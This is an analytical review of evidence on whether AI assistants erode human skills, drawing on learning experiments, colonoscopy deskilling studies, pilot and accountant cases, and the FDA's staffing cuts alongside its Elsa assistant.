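Wu and colleagues randomly assigned people different prices for help. Those with cheaper help asked for it about twice as often, and in the last phase they were as accurate as the others but slower. Because the assignment was random, the price could have caused these differences, but only the difference in time is reasonably clear. The differences in requests and in gains would both fail an ordinary significance test.

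The rest of their findings are correlations. In the last phase, the 49 people who had asked for help made 3.42 correct placements per minute, and the 75 who hadn't made 3.86. The 75 included 42 who had no help available and 33 who chose not to use it. People who find the puzzles hard may ask for more help and improve less, so this gap doesn't show that asking made anyone worse.

Wu and colleagues tried to deal with this by estimating each person's initial ability. After this adjustment, the number of requests had no relationship with later improvement. The share of time that people worked alone before asking was related to improvement, though the 95% interval for the estimate only just excluded zero (0.002 to 0.246). This fits the idea that it is better to try first and ask later, but it would also fit if quick learners needed help later. *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill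 Development* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study of logical reasoning, has the same limitation. It found that heavy users of AI did worse than comparable peers, while light users did about as well as similar people who used none.

For a regulatory department, the main burden of getting help is the time and effort it takes to ask. Most companies try to reduce that as much as they can.

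### Experiments in which the assistant did no harm

Karny, Mayer and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with AI Assistance*, had 189 people play a computer game for 16 minutes. The players steered a square to intercept moving objects worth different numbers of points. A planning program, not a language model, suggested where to click next. One group never got suggestions, one got them only in the first half, one only in the second half, and one throughout.

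The suggestions improved players' scores while they were available. In the second half, Karny and colleagues found neither a loss of skill nor a lasting benefit in players who had just lost the suggestions, compared with players who had never had them. The players improved with practice, so there was something to learn, and those who practised with suggestions apparently learned it about as well as the others.

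The experiment could have missed a modest effect. By a standard approximation, a comparison of two groups of 48 people has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of

2.8 × √(2/48) ≈ 0.57 standard deviations

All three of Liu and colleagues' effects were smaller than that, so the two teams' results may not conflict. This assistant may also have been harmless because players still had to steer and immediately saw the result of each move. The program couldn't play the game for them, whereas GPT-5 could do the fractions.

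In other experiments, AI helped people learn. Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Learning not cheating*, found that people who practised writing with an AI tool improved more than those who practised alone, although they put in less effort. In a second experiment, people who only saw an AI-written cover letter did as well as those who used the tool, so the benefit probably came from seeing a good example. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* describes a maths experiment with 274 participants, in which scores rose by 17% after help from ChatGPT and by less than 2% without help.

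These results show that using AI does not always prevent learning. People seem to learn less when the assistant does the step that the later test requires, and they may learn more when they can use its output as an example to imitate. This explanation fits most of the experiments, but none was designed to test it against other explanations.

### Months and years

None of these experiments can show whether experts lose skills over years. Liu and colleagues tested people after 10 to 15 minutes with the assistant, and they say they don't know whether the effect lasts even for hours. Shen and Tamkin's participants spent about an hour on the whole study. The chess training lasted 12 weeks, which is still short compared with a career, and its participants were learning the game.

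Trattner describes a longer, non-randomised study by Strömberg and colleagues that followed 26,811 Chinese secondary pupils over 30 months. After pupils began using AI, their homework scores rose but their closed-book exam scores fell. The study compared pupils who started using AI at different times, so its conclusion depends on the assumption that they would otherwise have developed similarly.

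An experiment on experts would have to withhold an assistant from half of them for years, which few employers would accept. The evidence comes instead from observing experts at work. For example, doctors detected fewer growths in colonoscopies done without AI after their clinics introduced it.

### A junior associate with an assistant from the first day

Suppose a new associate in a regulatory department gets the coating question in her first week. Without an assistant, she opens the 2004 guidance, finds the default of CBE-30 and perhaps stops there. A senior colleague returns her draft and asks whether FDA has inspected the second factory for tablets, so she goes back to the guidance and finds the exceptions. With an assistant that works well, she gets the default and the exceptions at once, and her first draft is better, but she has made no mistake to learn from.

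She may not learn the habit of asking about things that nobody has mentioned, such as the thicker coat. None of the experiments tested that habit. The fault-finding questions in Shen and Tamkin's quiz come closest, and the assistant lowered scores most on those questions.

The effect may be larger at work than in the experiments. The associate will use the assistant for months, and like the chess students she may ask for more help over time, even if she knows she shouldn't. Feedback is also slower. A programmer sees an error message within seconds, but FDA has 30 days to object to a CBE-30, and the associate may never hear about an omission.

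Other differences could make the effect smaller for a new associate. She needs the knowledge for her career, while the people who solved fractions online were paid the same whatever they answered. The experiments also mostly compared using AI with working alone, but a new associate without an assistant would often ask a colleague. If the colleague simply gives her the answer, she may learn no more than she would from the assistant. Shen and Tamkin list the lack of a comparison with human help among the limits of their study.

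She may also see more cases with the assistant. Shen and Tamkin cut their experiment from five tasks to two, partly because people with the assistant were finishing more tasks and so meeting more concepts. That was sensible in an experiment, but at work the extra exposure would be a benefit. If she learned 60% as much from each case but handled twice as many, she would learn 20% more overall. This depends on the assistant saving time, which it did not clearly do in their study, and on the department giving her varied cases.

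A manager could easily misjudge how much an associate has learned after a year of producing good drafts with an assistant. The associate may be able to catch the assistant's errors or may only be passing on its answers, and her drafts will look the same either way until the assistant gets one wrong. The Turkish pupils with GPT Tutor did more than twice as well as the control group during practice but no better in the exam. When Wu and colleagues used people's performance in the middle phase to predict how they would do alone, the prediction was about 6% too high for those who had asked for help.

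## Studies of skill loss in working professionals

The most direct measurement so far of decline in people who already had a skill comes from a study of doctors in Poland, who found fewer growths after their clinics introduced AI. Researchers have also looked for skill loss in airline pilots, accountants, and doctors in Japan and Norway. How far these findings apply to regulatory reviewers depends on which skills each job uses.

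### Colonoscopies in Poland

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist moves a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that detects suspected growths. After that, examinations were randomly assigned, by date, to be done with or without it.

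Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 28 years' experience, according to Zhou (2025) in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. They found an adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) before AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterward, a difference of −6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval −10.5 to −1.6).

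The endoscopists found about as many advanced adenomas per examination as before (0.062 and 0.063), and found cancer in six patients before and eight after. Any loss therefore seems to have mainly affected less dangerous growths, but the numbers are too small to rule out an effect on the serious ones.

### Other explanations for the decline

The patients in the two periods were different people. Women made up 62% of them before the introduction and 55% after. But in this study men had 1.78 times the odds of an adenoma being found, so having more men should have raised the detection rate. One can check this with the odds ratio, which compares examinations that found an adenoma with those that didn't:

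odds ratio = (145 / 503) / (226 / 569) = 0.73

After Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for recorded differences, the ratio was 0.69 (95% interval 0.53 to 0.89), so those differences don't explain the decline, though unrecorded ones might. Zhou points out that the paper is unclear about whether all the later patients in the group without AI were randomly assigned to it.

Workload may also have changed. The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* gives results for 734 examinations with AI. With the 648 done without it, the total after AI was introduced was 1,382, compared with 795 before. If these counts cover the centres' whole caseload, the endoscopists became much busier, and hurried endoscopists miss more. But the number could have risen because the trial enrolled a larger share of patients. The study did not report how long endoscopists spent withdrawing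 the camera, which is when they inspect the bowel, so it can't show whether they were rushing.

The detection rate with AI was 25.3%, lower than the 28.4% that the endoscopists had achieved before AI was introduced. This is unexpected because AI usually raises detection. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which it rose from 36.7% to 44.7% with AI. Healthier patients, busier endoscopists, or a loss of skill that AI only partly offset could have lowered detection both with and without AI. The three-point gap is also small enough to be due to chance.

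Another weakness is that the two time windows were short, one in autumn and the other in winter, so a seasonal pattern or an existing downward trend could look like an effect of AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives both as possible explanations, along with changes in the mix of patients. Data from centres that did not introduce AI in those months would have helped rule out these explanations.

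Even if AI caused the decline, the endoscopists probably hadn't forgotten how to recognise an adenoma. They had decades of experience, and almost half of the examinations counted after AI was introduced were still done without it. They may have changed how they looked at the screen. Zhou mentions an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which people's eyes travelled a shorter distance over colonoscopy videos when AI was marking growths. A habit of waiting for the marks could persist on days without them. That would be closer to automation bias than to deskilling in the narrow sense, and it might be easier to reverse.

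In a letter that shares the study's title, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "skill reallocation". They argue that people practise less of what a tool does reliably and focus more on other parts of the task, such as exposing hidden areas of the bowel. They consider this harmless as long as institutions preserve the skills people need when the tool is absent or wrong. The distinction is reasonable, but the study offers little evidence that it applies here, because one would expect endoscopists who exposed more of the bowel to find more adenomas. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori call their work hypothesis-generating and ask for trials to test whether the effect is real.

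### Three years in Japan

Okumura and colleagues followed 53 endoscopists for three years and found no decline. Their short summary, *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), describes 4,712 colonoscopies, some with AI and some without, in patients matched on recorded characteristics. Endoscopists who had previously found adenomas in at least 25% of examinations kept improving in procedures without AI. Those who started below 25% did not change significantly.

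To follow each group's progress, the team used a cumulative sum. In its simplest form, this adds up the differences between results and an expected rate:

*S* = Σ (*x*ᵢ − *p*)

Here *xᵢ* is 1 if examination *i* finds an adenoma and 0 if it doesn't, and *p* is the expected detection rate. The sum stays roughly level while detection matches the expected rate and drifts downwards if detection gets worse. It can reveal a gradual decline that a single comparison of two periods might miss, but it can't show what caused a change.

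Three years is more relevant than three months to concerns about working with an assistant throughout a career. But the study had no comparison group that never used AI. Endoscopists may improve over three years anyway, and the strong ones might have improved even faster without AI. *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), a generally favourable editorial, notes that the study took place at a single centre and that its team included developers of the AI system.

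Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, drew a more worrying conclusion from the same data. The rate of invasive cancer was 1.8% in the group without AI and 0.7% in the group with it. They suggest that AI may distract endoscopists with trivial growths. A regulatory assistant could similarly distract a reviewer if it listed ten minor documentation points and she spent her time on those instead of asking about the coat.

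Okumura's group answered in *Reply to Henry and East* that the numbers were small, with 31 cancers found without AI and 16 with it. The cancers averaged about 2 cm across, so endoscopists probably didn't need AI to see them. The group thinks the difference more likely came from unmeasured differences between the patients.

That is plausible, but it weakens their evidence against deskilling. If patients examined without AI had more disease than the matching accounted for, endoscopists would have found more in them even if they were searching less well. The reply also acknowledges that the endoscopists worked both with and without AI throughout, which makes it hard to separate the direct effects of AI from what they learned by using it.

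### Taking the AI away in Norway

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists before they had AI, while they used it and after they lost it. Mori also worked on the Polish study. The researchers measured the share of 5,013 examinations in which the endoscopists found at least one growth of 5 mm or more. The odds ratios in the table compare the last phase with the first and adjust for differences between endoscopists.

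| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |

Neither group changed significantly between the first and last phases. The inexperienced endoscopists' apparent improvement arose almost entirely because three of them, who had below-average detection rates, did only 14 to 25 examinations each in the last phase. By then the inexperienced group had gained well over a year of experience, so they may have learned less than they would have without AI, but there was no comparison group to show how much they would normally have improved.

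For the experienced endoscopists, the interval includes an odds ratio of 0.76, which would mean a drop from 28.3% to about 23%, so the study can't rule out a loss almost as large as the one in Poland. AI also did not improve their detection while they had it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that these endoscopists may have disliked the tool, and some found its sound signal disturbing. People who largely ignore an assistant are unlikely to lose skill by using it.

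The two studies also differ in that the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues think the harm may disappear some time after people stop using AI. The average for the last phase could also hide a short dip in performance just after AI was removed. A reviewer who uses an assistant every day and occasionally has to judge its answer without help is more like the Polish endoscopists.

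There is some evidence that AI can help trainees. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) looked back at six endoscopists and found better quality measures in the later colonoscopies of those who had trained with AI. The group was so small that differences in talent or teaching could easily account for this.

### Pilots who had the chart in front of them

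Flying a modern airliner is less like medicine but more like following a regulation, because pilots have to apply written procedures in the right order. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, most of them in highly automated aircraft.

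The pilots' ability to scan instruments and control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact, even though only two of the 16 said they at least sometimes practised with all the relevant automation off. In one hand-flown version of an abandoned landing, however, they missed 12 of 32 speed targets. They had more serious trouble navigating without the flight management computer, which normally tracks the route and sets up each step. All had learned to navigate with radio beacons, but none still practised it.

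| Navigation task without the computer | Pilots who made a significant error |
|---|---|
| Tune the radio beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Fly to the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Set the final approach course | 4 of 16 |
| Identify the point for abandoning the landing | 7 of 16 |
| Stay above the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 |
| Fly the published heading after abandoning the landing | 6 of 16 |

Only one pilot completed the exercise without any of the errors that Casner and colleagues described. The pilots still knew how to operate the radio equipment, but they made mistakes when they failed to go back to the chart, work out where they were and decide what to do next. Four missed a descent to an altitude they had just read aloud from the chart.

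The researchers also introduced instrument faults after secretly disabling the system that warns of them. When an altimeter gave a wrong reading, all 16 pilots remarked that something was odd, but only 11 checked it against the other altimeters. All five who didn't check strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude, and so did seven of the 11 who checked. Pilots who said they practised dealing with puzzling instruments in training did no better, perhaps because that training covers only a few familiar faults.

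About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Those who reported more thoughts unrelated to the flight made more navigation errors (*r* = 0.56). Casner and colleagues think pilots may keep their cognitive skills if they actively follow what the automation is doing. This is encouraging for having reviewers work through an assistant's reasoning, but the evidence is only a correlation among 16 pilots, and people whose minds wander easily might navigate badly even without years of automation.

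A more basic limitation of the study is that nobody had tested these pilots before they began using automation. The pilots had once trained in these skills, so Casner and colleagues infer that the skills faded. They describe an older experiment that supports this inference, in which Mengelkoch and colleagues (1971) trained people to proficiency and tested them again after four months without flying. The trainees kept most of their physical control of the aircraft but became significantly worse at recalling steps, keeping track of them and recognising abnormal situations. That experiment had a baseline, but its pilots had stopped flying altogether, whereas airline pilots continue to supervise the automation, as reviewers continue to read an assistant's answers.

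### Accountants and auditors

The accountants at AccComp did work even closer to regulatory affairs. Their firm had removed the program that calculated depreciation. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues were interviewing staff there about automation, and had not planned to study skill loss, when three experienced accountants said they were struggling to manage fixed assets without the program.

Some of the accountants had lost a skill, while others seem never to have fully learned it. One had worked at the firm for 15 years and handled fixed assets extensively, but felt unsure how to do the task once the program was gone. Two others, who had joined the department around the time the program arrived, knew the standard cases but never learned the finer points because the program dealt with those. A manager would have seen the same problem in all three, but the remedy might differ, since the first needed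 to refresh old knowledge and the others had to learn something new.

The program could show how it had calculated each figure, and it notified users when and why a change in the law had altered its calculations, but the accountants rarely looked at these explanations. When the head of the unit asked an accountant where some numbers in a tax report came from, the accountant replied that they came from the program's report. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues think the explanations may even have increased reliance on the program, because people felt reassured that they could consult them. An AI assistant's citations could have the same effect on a reviewer who trusts them because they are there but seldom opens them.

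The evidence is 25 interviews with 16 people, only four of whom had experienced the skill loss themselves. Those four described it from memory, and nobody had tested their skills before, during or after the years they used the program. But clients and the tax agency noticed errors, which provides some outside confirmation.

According to Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, older studies of auditors suggest that heavy reliance on audit support systems can erode even highly experienced auditors' skills, but few studies have tested how far reliance leads to skill loss. The studies they cite include one by Dowling and colleagues (2008) on what long-term users of these systems know. The systems predate language models, but auditors, like reviewers, have to decide whether documents satisfy a set of rules.

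A survey of knowledge workers by Lee and colleagues (2025) is weaker evidence about skill loss because it relied on people's own reports of how much mental effort they put into work with generative AI. Someone can put in less effort and keep the skill, as an expert does with a routine form. At most, reported effort may help identify people at risk of losing skill.

### Which skills fade, and which ones reviewers need

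The colonoscopy studies measured a visual skill that regulatory reviewers don't need. An endoscopist may have only a moment to spot a growth before the camera moves past it, whereas a reviewer can reread a guidance document, so it would be a mistake to expect reviewers to get worse by the same six points. But reviewers could still develop the habit of waiting for a machine to point things out, because they also have to search for things that nobody has marked. A reviewer who gets used to reading only the sentences that an assistant highlights may stop looking for exceptions elsewhere in the document.

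Remembering procedure matters less in regulatory work than in a cockpit. A reviewer who forgets how many batches need stability testing can look it up in SUPAC-IR, and the main loss is a few minutes.

Knowing which rule applies and what to check next is the skill reviewers most need to keep. The pilots had the chart and the accountants had access to the tax law, but both groups failed to do things those documents required. This finding is the most likely to carry over to regulatory work because it doesn't depend on eyesight or physical control. Time pressure can't fully explain it, since the accountants didn't have to act within seconds.

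The evidence for it is weaker than the evidence on colonoscopy, because it comes from one test of sixteen pilots and the recollections of four accountants. Reviewers might also keep this skill for longer than the accountants did, because their questions vary more than depreciation work does and their assistants make more mistakes. The accountants' experience is therefore a better guide to what could happen with a very accurate assistant than to what happens with a mediocre one.

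A company that wants to know whether its own reviewers are losing skill would have to test them without the assistant before introducing it and again later. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change in the share of correct answers from *p*₁ to *p*₂, each round needs roughly

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

answers, if they are independent. A drop from 70% to 60% would take about 350 answers per round, or nearly 60 from each of six reviewers. A drop from 70% to 65% would take almost 1,400. A small department could therefore lose a noticeable amount of skill before any test it could afford would reliably detect it.

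## Assistants and staffing at the FDA and in drug companies

In 2025 the FDA lost almost a fifth of the staff at its two main drug-review centres and gave its remaining employees an assistant called Elsa. It is hard to treat this as a full-scale trial of replacing experts, because the cuts began before most staff had Elsa and there seems to be no published measurement of how accurate the FDA's reviewers were before or after.

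### Layoffs, then Elsa

In April 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., announced cuts of about 10,000 jobs across his department, including around 3,500 at the FDA, according to *FDA's drug and biologics centers report steep drop in headcount* (Eglovitch, 2025). In early May the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, announced plans to use AI throughout the agency and review new therapies faster. The agency launched Elsa, a generative AI tool, on 2 June, a month ahead of schedule, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA, facing 4% budget cut, launches generative AI tool Elsa*.

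The FDA described Elsa as a tool for reading, writing and summarising, and said it followed a successful pilot with scientific reviewers. Staff were already using it to review clinical protocols and pick out priority targets for inspection. It could also compare drug labels and summarise reports of side effects. Staff asked it regulatory questions too. RAPS's *FDA* (2025) reports that some said it answered them accurately, while others noted that its training data ended in April 2024. A model with that limit can't use later guidance unless someone gives it the document.

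### Invented studies and the agency's replies

At a conference that June, the FDA's chief AI officer, Jeremy Walsh, said that Elsa "can't hallucinate" when people work on documents, because the system forces it to cite them. He later told RAPS that this applied only when users asked questions of a document library, and that otherwise Elsa could hallucinate like any other large language model. Later that summer, several FDA employees told CNN that Elsa regularly made up studies and misrepresented research, according to The Decoder's *FDA bets on AI and cloud monitoring for clinical trials*. Walsh again acknowledged that it could hallucinate.

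The employees' reports show that some of Elsa's answers contained invented studies, but not how many. Walsh said about 6,000 people used Elsa each week. If each of them asked ten questions a week and 1% of the answers contained an invented study, there would be 600 such answers. Staff could then truthfully say that it happened regularly, even though 99% of answers didn't have the problem. The reports also cover only the errors that somebody noticed.

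Requiring an assistant to cite its sources mainly helps with invented sources, which are the easiest errors to check. It helps less when the system retrieves the wrong passage. In the FDA's earlier test on its own guidance, retrieving the wrong passage caused more of the worst answers than hallucination did.

Walsh's other reply was that FDA's staff are brilliant people who notice when something is wrong, and that several layers of them look at the work before it leaves the agency. Suppose there are *m* layers and each catches a share *d* of the errors that reach it. The share that gets past all of them is

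(1 − *d*)*ᵐ*

At the 34% detection rate from the CORA experiment, three layers would let through 0.66³, or about 29% of the errors. Real layers would probably let through more, because an error that is hard for one person to notice is usually hard for the next, who may also assume that a colleague has checked. But FDA's reviewers have more time than the physicians in that experiment and can consult each other, so their detection rate may be much higher, though Walsh gave no figure for it.

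### A new version with access to the agency's data

*US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review* (Athni, 2026) reports that FDA released Elsa 4.0 on 6 May 2026. By then the agency had replaced Elsa's underlying model, Anthropic's Claude, with Google's Gemini. The new version can draft documents, make charts, run custom agents and search web data, although FDA says it is not connected to the internet.

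The bigger change was that staff could query the agency's data directly through Elsa, instead of uploading documents to each chat. To allow this, FDA combined more than 40 sources of application and submission data into a platform called HALO (Harmonized AI & Lifecycle Operations for Data) and began connecting it to Elsa.

This could prevent some errors. For example, an assistant connected to the company's approved application could look up whether a tablet is delayed-release. But choosing which documents to open is also part of a reviewer's skill. The airline pilots and accountants who had relied on automation had trouble with this kind of step, knowing what to consult next. A reviewer who lets Elsa collect the documents, instead of collecting them herself, may not realise that something is missing. Athni warns that a retrieval error could now also spread through later stages of a review.

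Reviewers may also have to look for a new kind of error. *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting* (2026), by the law firm Skadden, points out that FDA is not allowed to use one company's application to inform its review of another's. If a reviewer asks how the agency has classified similar coating moves, the answer might draw on a competitor's confidential file. FDA officials told the meeting that the system records which data an answer came from, which should help reviewers check this.

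One of those officials, Steven Musser, said that AI may report that 100 papers found a substance dangerous and three did not, without considering which studies were better. He leads research on food, but the same limit applies to drugs. The answers could also differ from one query to the next.

The FDA had said publicly that it did not use AI for enforcement or external communications. According to Skadden, officials at the meeting acknowledged using it in connection with warning letters about drug promotion. A company that receives such a letter can't easily tell how carefully a person checked its reasoning.

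### New leaders and open jobs

Makary left later in May 2026. Walsh and the acting chief information officer, Sridhar Mantha, had also left by July. That month, *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) quoted the regulatory strategist Tala Fakhouri as saying it was unclear who led and governed AI across the agency. The acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, said AI was still a top priority.

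In September the health department created the post of deputy commissioner for technology and AI. It went to Jared Seehafer, who had co-founded a company that helps drugmakers with compliance, according to BioSpace's *Acting CBER, CDER heads become permanent as FDA works to restore stability*. FDA still had no permanent commissioner by December, when Gardner (2026), in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*, reported another temporary appointment. FDA's promise that experts check Elsa's work came in a press release that quoted Makary and Walsh, so their successors now decide whether to keep it.

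Those successors also have jobs to fill. In June 2026, the FDA was trying to hire about 2,200 people and had about 600 in onboarding, its acting chief of staff said in BioSpace's *FDA hiring 2,200 people to staff up after last year’s DOGE cuts* (2026). In November it still had more than 1,000 open jobs, according to Bilodeau's *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (2026).

### Which staffing figures to trust

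The best figures come from the FDA's *Center for Drug Evaluation and Research & Center for Biologics Evaluation and Research*, a set of quarterly hiring tables for the centres that review most medicines. The table below combines these figures with the main events.

| End of quarter | Drug centre | Biologics centre | Both | Events in the quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 6,044 | 1,373 | 7,417 | |
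| December 2024 | 6,058 | 1,420 | 7,478 | |
| March 2025 | 5,937 | 1,418 | 7,355 | Hiring falls sharply |
| June 2025 | 5,691 | 1,339 | 7,030 | Layoffs in April, Elsa in June |
| September 2025 | 4,951 | 1,149 | 6,100 | |
| December 2025 | 4,888 | 1,122 | 6,010 | |

The two centres' combined staff shrank by 18% in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, and by just under 20% in the calendar year. The second figure fits Gingery's (2026) headline, *US FDA Says One-Fifth Of Review Staff Lost In 2025*. The often-repeated figure of 3,500 is not comparable because it counts the April layoffs across the whole agency, some of which the department began to reverse in May. FDA's tables cover only the two centres, but they include people who retired or resigned.

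Some press reports misread the tables. The biologics centre had 194 departures between July and September 2025 and 325 in the whole fiscal year, but BioCentury's *Quantifying the exodus at FDA* gives 325 for the quarter. The drug centre had 4,951 staff at the end of September 2025, but Eglovitch reports 5,044.

Staffing has been slow to recover. By the end of September 2026 the drug centre had gained 10 people and the biologics centre had lost 36, according to BioSpace's *CBER, CDER directors work to right the ship*. If those are totals for the fiscal year, the two centres had about 6,070 employees, still 18% fewer than two years earlier. An FDA spokesperson said hiring activity was up more than 260% on 2025, but that increase is from a low base, since the drug centre hired only 126 people in fiscal 2025, compared with 546 the year before.

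### Did Elsa replace the people who left?

Officials said Elsa was there to help staff. "Removing tedious burdens for staff enables them to focus more on science," Makary said when version 4.0 came out. The FDA added that its experts verify all the inputs, the analysis and how staff use the outputs.

Others connected Elsa with the lost jobs. Fierce Biotech reported the launch alongside the April layoffs and a budget proposal that would remove another 1,940 salaries. The Decoder linked the FDA's later AI plans to the deep cuts and noted that the agency was getting no extra staff for the plans. At the meeting Skadden covered, Tiffany Branch, director of the FDA's management office, acknowledged that concerns about job displacement are real. Athni worried that too few people might be left to verify Elsa's output.

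Elsa is unlikely to have caused the cuts. Most staff did not have it when the layoffs began, and the cuts also affected parts of the health department that Elsa was not built for. The drug centre hired 102 people in the last three months of 2024 but only 13 in the next three, before either the layoffs or the launch.

Many of the people recorded as leaving the two centres after the launch had retired, lost their jobs or gone on administrative leave earlier in the year, according to Steven Grossman, a consultant whom Eglovitch interviewed. The staffing table shows that the centres lost 325 people between April and June 2025 and 930 between July and September, but Grossman explains that the later figures reflect when people formally left.

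The timing doesn't rule out every link between the cuts and AI. Officials may have expected AI to take over some of the work when they planned the cuts, since FDA staff had been testing such tools for some time. Only the planning documents could show whether they did. The cuts may also have led to more use of Elsa, because people with too much work have more reason to try a tool meant to save time.

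Elsa could still replace people if it makes the agency less willing to refill their posts. The evidence so far is against this, since FDA is trying to hire and Makary said savings of at least $120 million a year would help pay for up to 3,000 scientists. The previous year's budget proposal suggests the opposite, but it doesn't show that anyone wanted to cut the salaries because of Elsa.

On this evidence, the FDA did not replace reviewers with an assistant, but the reason for the cuts may make little difference to the reviewers who remain. If the amount of work stayed the same, each of them had about 22% more of it by September 2025, and an assistant was available to do part of it. The cycle of staffing cuts and skill loss could begin at the FDA whatever caused the cuts.

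### The claimed gains

Walsh said the share of FDA staff who regularly used generative AI rose from about 1% in early 2025 to over 80% about a year later. In early pilots, AI reportedly cut the time for administrative tasks from ten days to 20 minutes. The Decoder reports both figures, which come from the FDA itself. The first figure measures how many staff regularly use AI, not how accurate it is.

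The second is hard to interpret without knowing what the tasks were. Ten days might mean ten days of work, or an hour of work and a long wait for a colleague to send a file. It is also unclear whether the 20 minutes include checking the result. If the task took ten days of careful work, nobody could verify all the inputs and analysis in 20 minutes. The claimed saving and the promise of full verification can both be true only if most of the ten days were spent waiting, copying or doing something else that needs little checking.

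Officials at the meeting Skadden covered said AI had achieved 98% accuracy in redaction, the blacking out of confidential information before FDA releases documents to the public. That figure doesn't separate errors that hide a harmless sentence from errors that publish a trade secret. It is also weak evidence of how well Elsa would answer a question about a site change.

They also said staff used to spend about half their time gathering the information needed for a review. This allows a rough estimate of whether Elsa could make up for the lost staff. Grossman calculated that the remaining employees of the two centres would have to be 20% more productive to do the same work as before. Let *x* be the share of gathering time that Elsa saves, after subtracting the time spent checking its answers. The time needed for each piece of work then has to fall in proportion to the staff:

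1 − 0.5*x* = 6,100 / 7,417

This gives *x* ≈ 0.36, so Elsa would have to save a little over a third of the gathering time, or more than half if checking used up a third of the gross saving. That seems possible for a good tool, though Grossman doubted such a gain was achievable and thought it would take several years if it was.

The estimate favours Elsa because it treats all employees as equally productive. PharmaVoice reports that an early-retirement programme led many managers with decades of experience to leave. They were best able to handle applications that don't fit an established pattern, and gathering documents faster doesn't replace that ability.

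### Review times and reviewers' skill

FDA met nearly all its deadlines for the 53 novel drugs it approved in 2025, according to an Endpoints News analysis summarised in *FDA Drug Reviews Held Steady in 2025 Despite Historic Staffing Losses* (2026), by the consultancy The FDA Group. One might expect late decisions if the cuts had seriously damaged FDA's work. But the analysis covers only approved drugs, so it leaves out those still waiting for a late decision at the end of the year.

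The FDA made about 79 decisions on medicines in the first half of 2026, down 7% from 85 in the same period of 2025, according to BioSpace's *Despite chaos and churn, FDA decisions hold mostly steady in H1 2026* (2026). Approvals of novel drugs rose from 19 to 26. The staff of the two centres had fallen by about 18% between March and December 2025, so decisions per employee rose by roughly 14%.

Elsa may have contributed to that rise, but longer hours or a decision to put deadlines before other work may have contributed too. Grossman calls approvals a lagging indicator because they depend on work that staff did months earlier. He also suspects that some staff rushed to finish cases before leaving in early 2025, which would make that half-year a poor baseline.

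Some evidence suggests that other work suffered. In *FDA staffing exodus degrading oversight* (2025), eight leaders of companies and institutions told BioCentury that departures were slowing their contact with FDA and worsening its guidance on early- and mid-stage development. Answering companies' questions is closer to regulatory question-answering than approving drugs is, and an agency under pressure could do it badly while still meeting its approval deadlines. These were opinions from people with an interest in faster service, and most of the article's sources spoke anonymously.

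None of this measures whether reviewers' decisions were right. There seems to be no published independent audit of Elsa, and no published test of how well FDA reviewers work without it. The agency has an internal framework, REN Bench, that checks language models' output against its own data. Its results would show the assistant's error rate, but not the share of errors that reviewers catch. Athni suggests that reviewers may lose skill as they deal less directly with the evidence, but offers no data.

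If a test found that FDA's reviewers had become worse on average, the departures alone might explain it. Suppose that, without help, 20 veterans in a group of 100 reviewers would answer 90% of questions correctly and the other 80 would answer 75%. The group's average is 78%. When the veterans retire, it falls to 75%, although nobody has lost any skill. To detect deskilling, FDA would have to test the same people twice.

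### A drug-information assistant at Sandoz

*Experiences Developing an AI Chatbot in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (2026), by Abedu, Owolabi and colleagues, describes an assistant they built for a global drug company. They don't name the company, but two of them work at Sandoz, a maker of generic medicines. The assistant answers questions about the company's products, such as how to store a drug or whether a patient can take it with another drug. It doesn't cover what the law requires of the company, so its design is more relevant here than the questions it answers.

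The assistant produces an answer in four steps.

1. It identifies the drug in the question. If the drug comes in several forms, it asks the user which one they mean.
2. It compares the question with a list of frequently asked questions. If one is similar enough, it bases its answer on the stored reply.
3. Otherwise it searches the drug's official monograph and a list of approved websites, which experts have ranked by reliability, and a language model writes an answer from what it finds.
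4. It shows the sources and a confidence score. Depending on the source, the score combines the similarity of the retrieved text, the reliability of the website and the probabilities that the model assigned to its own words.

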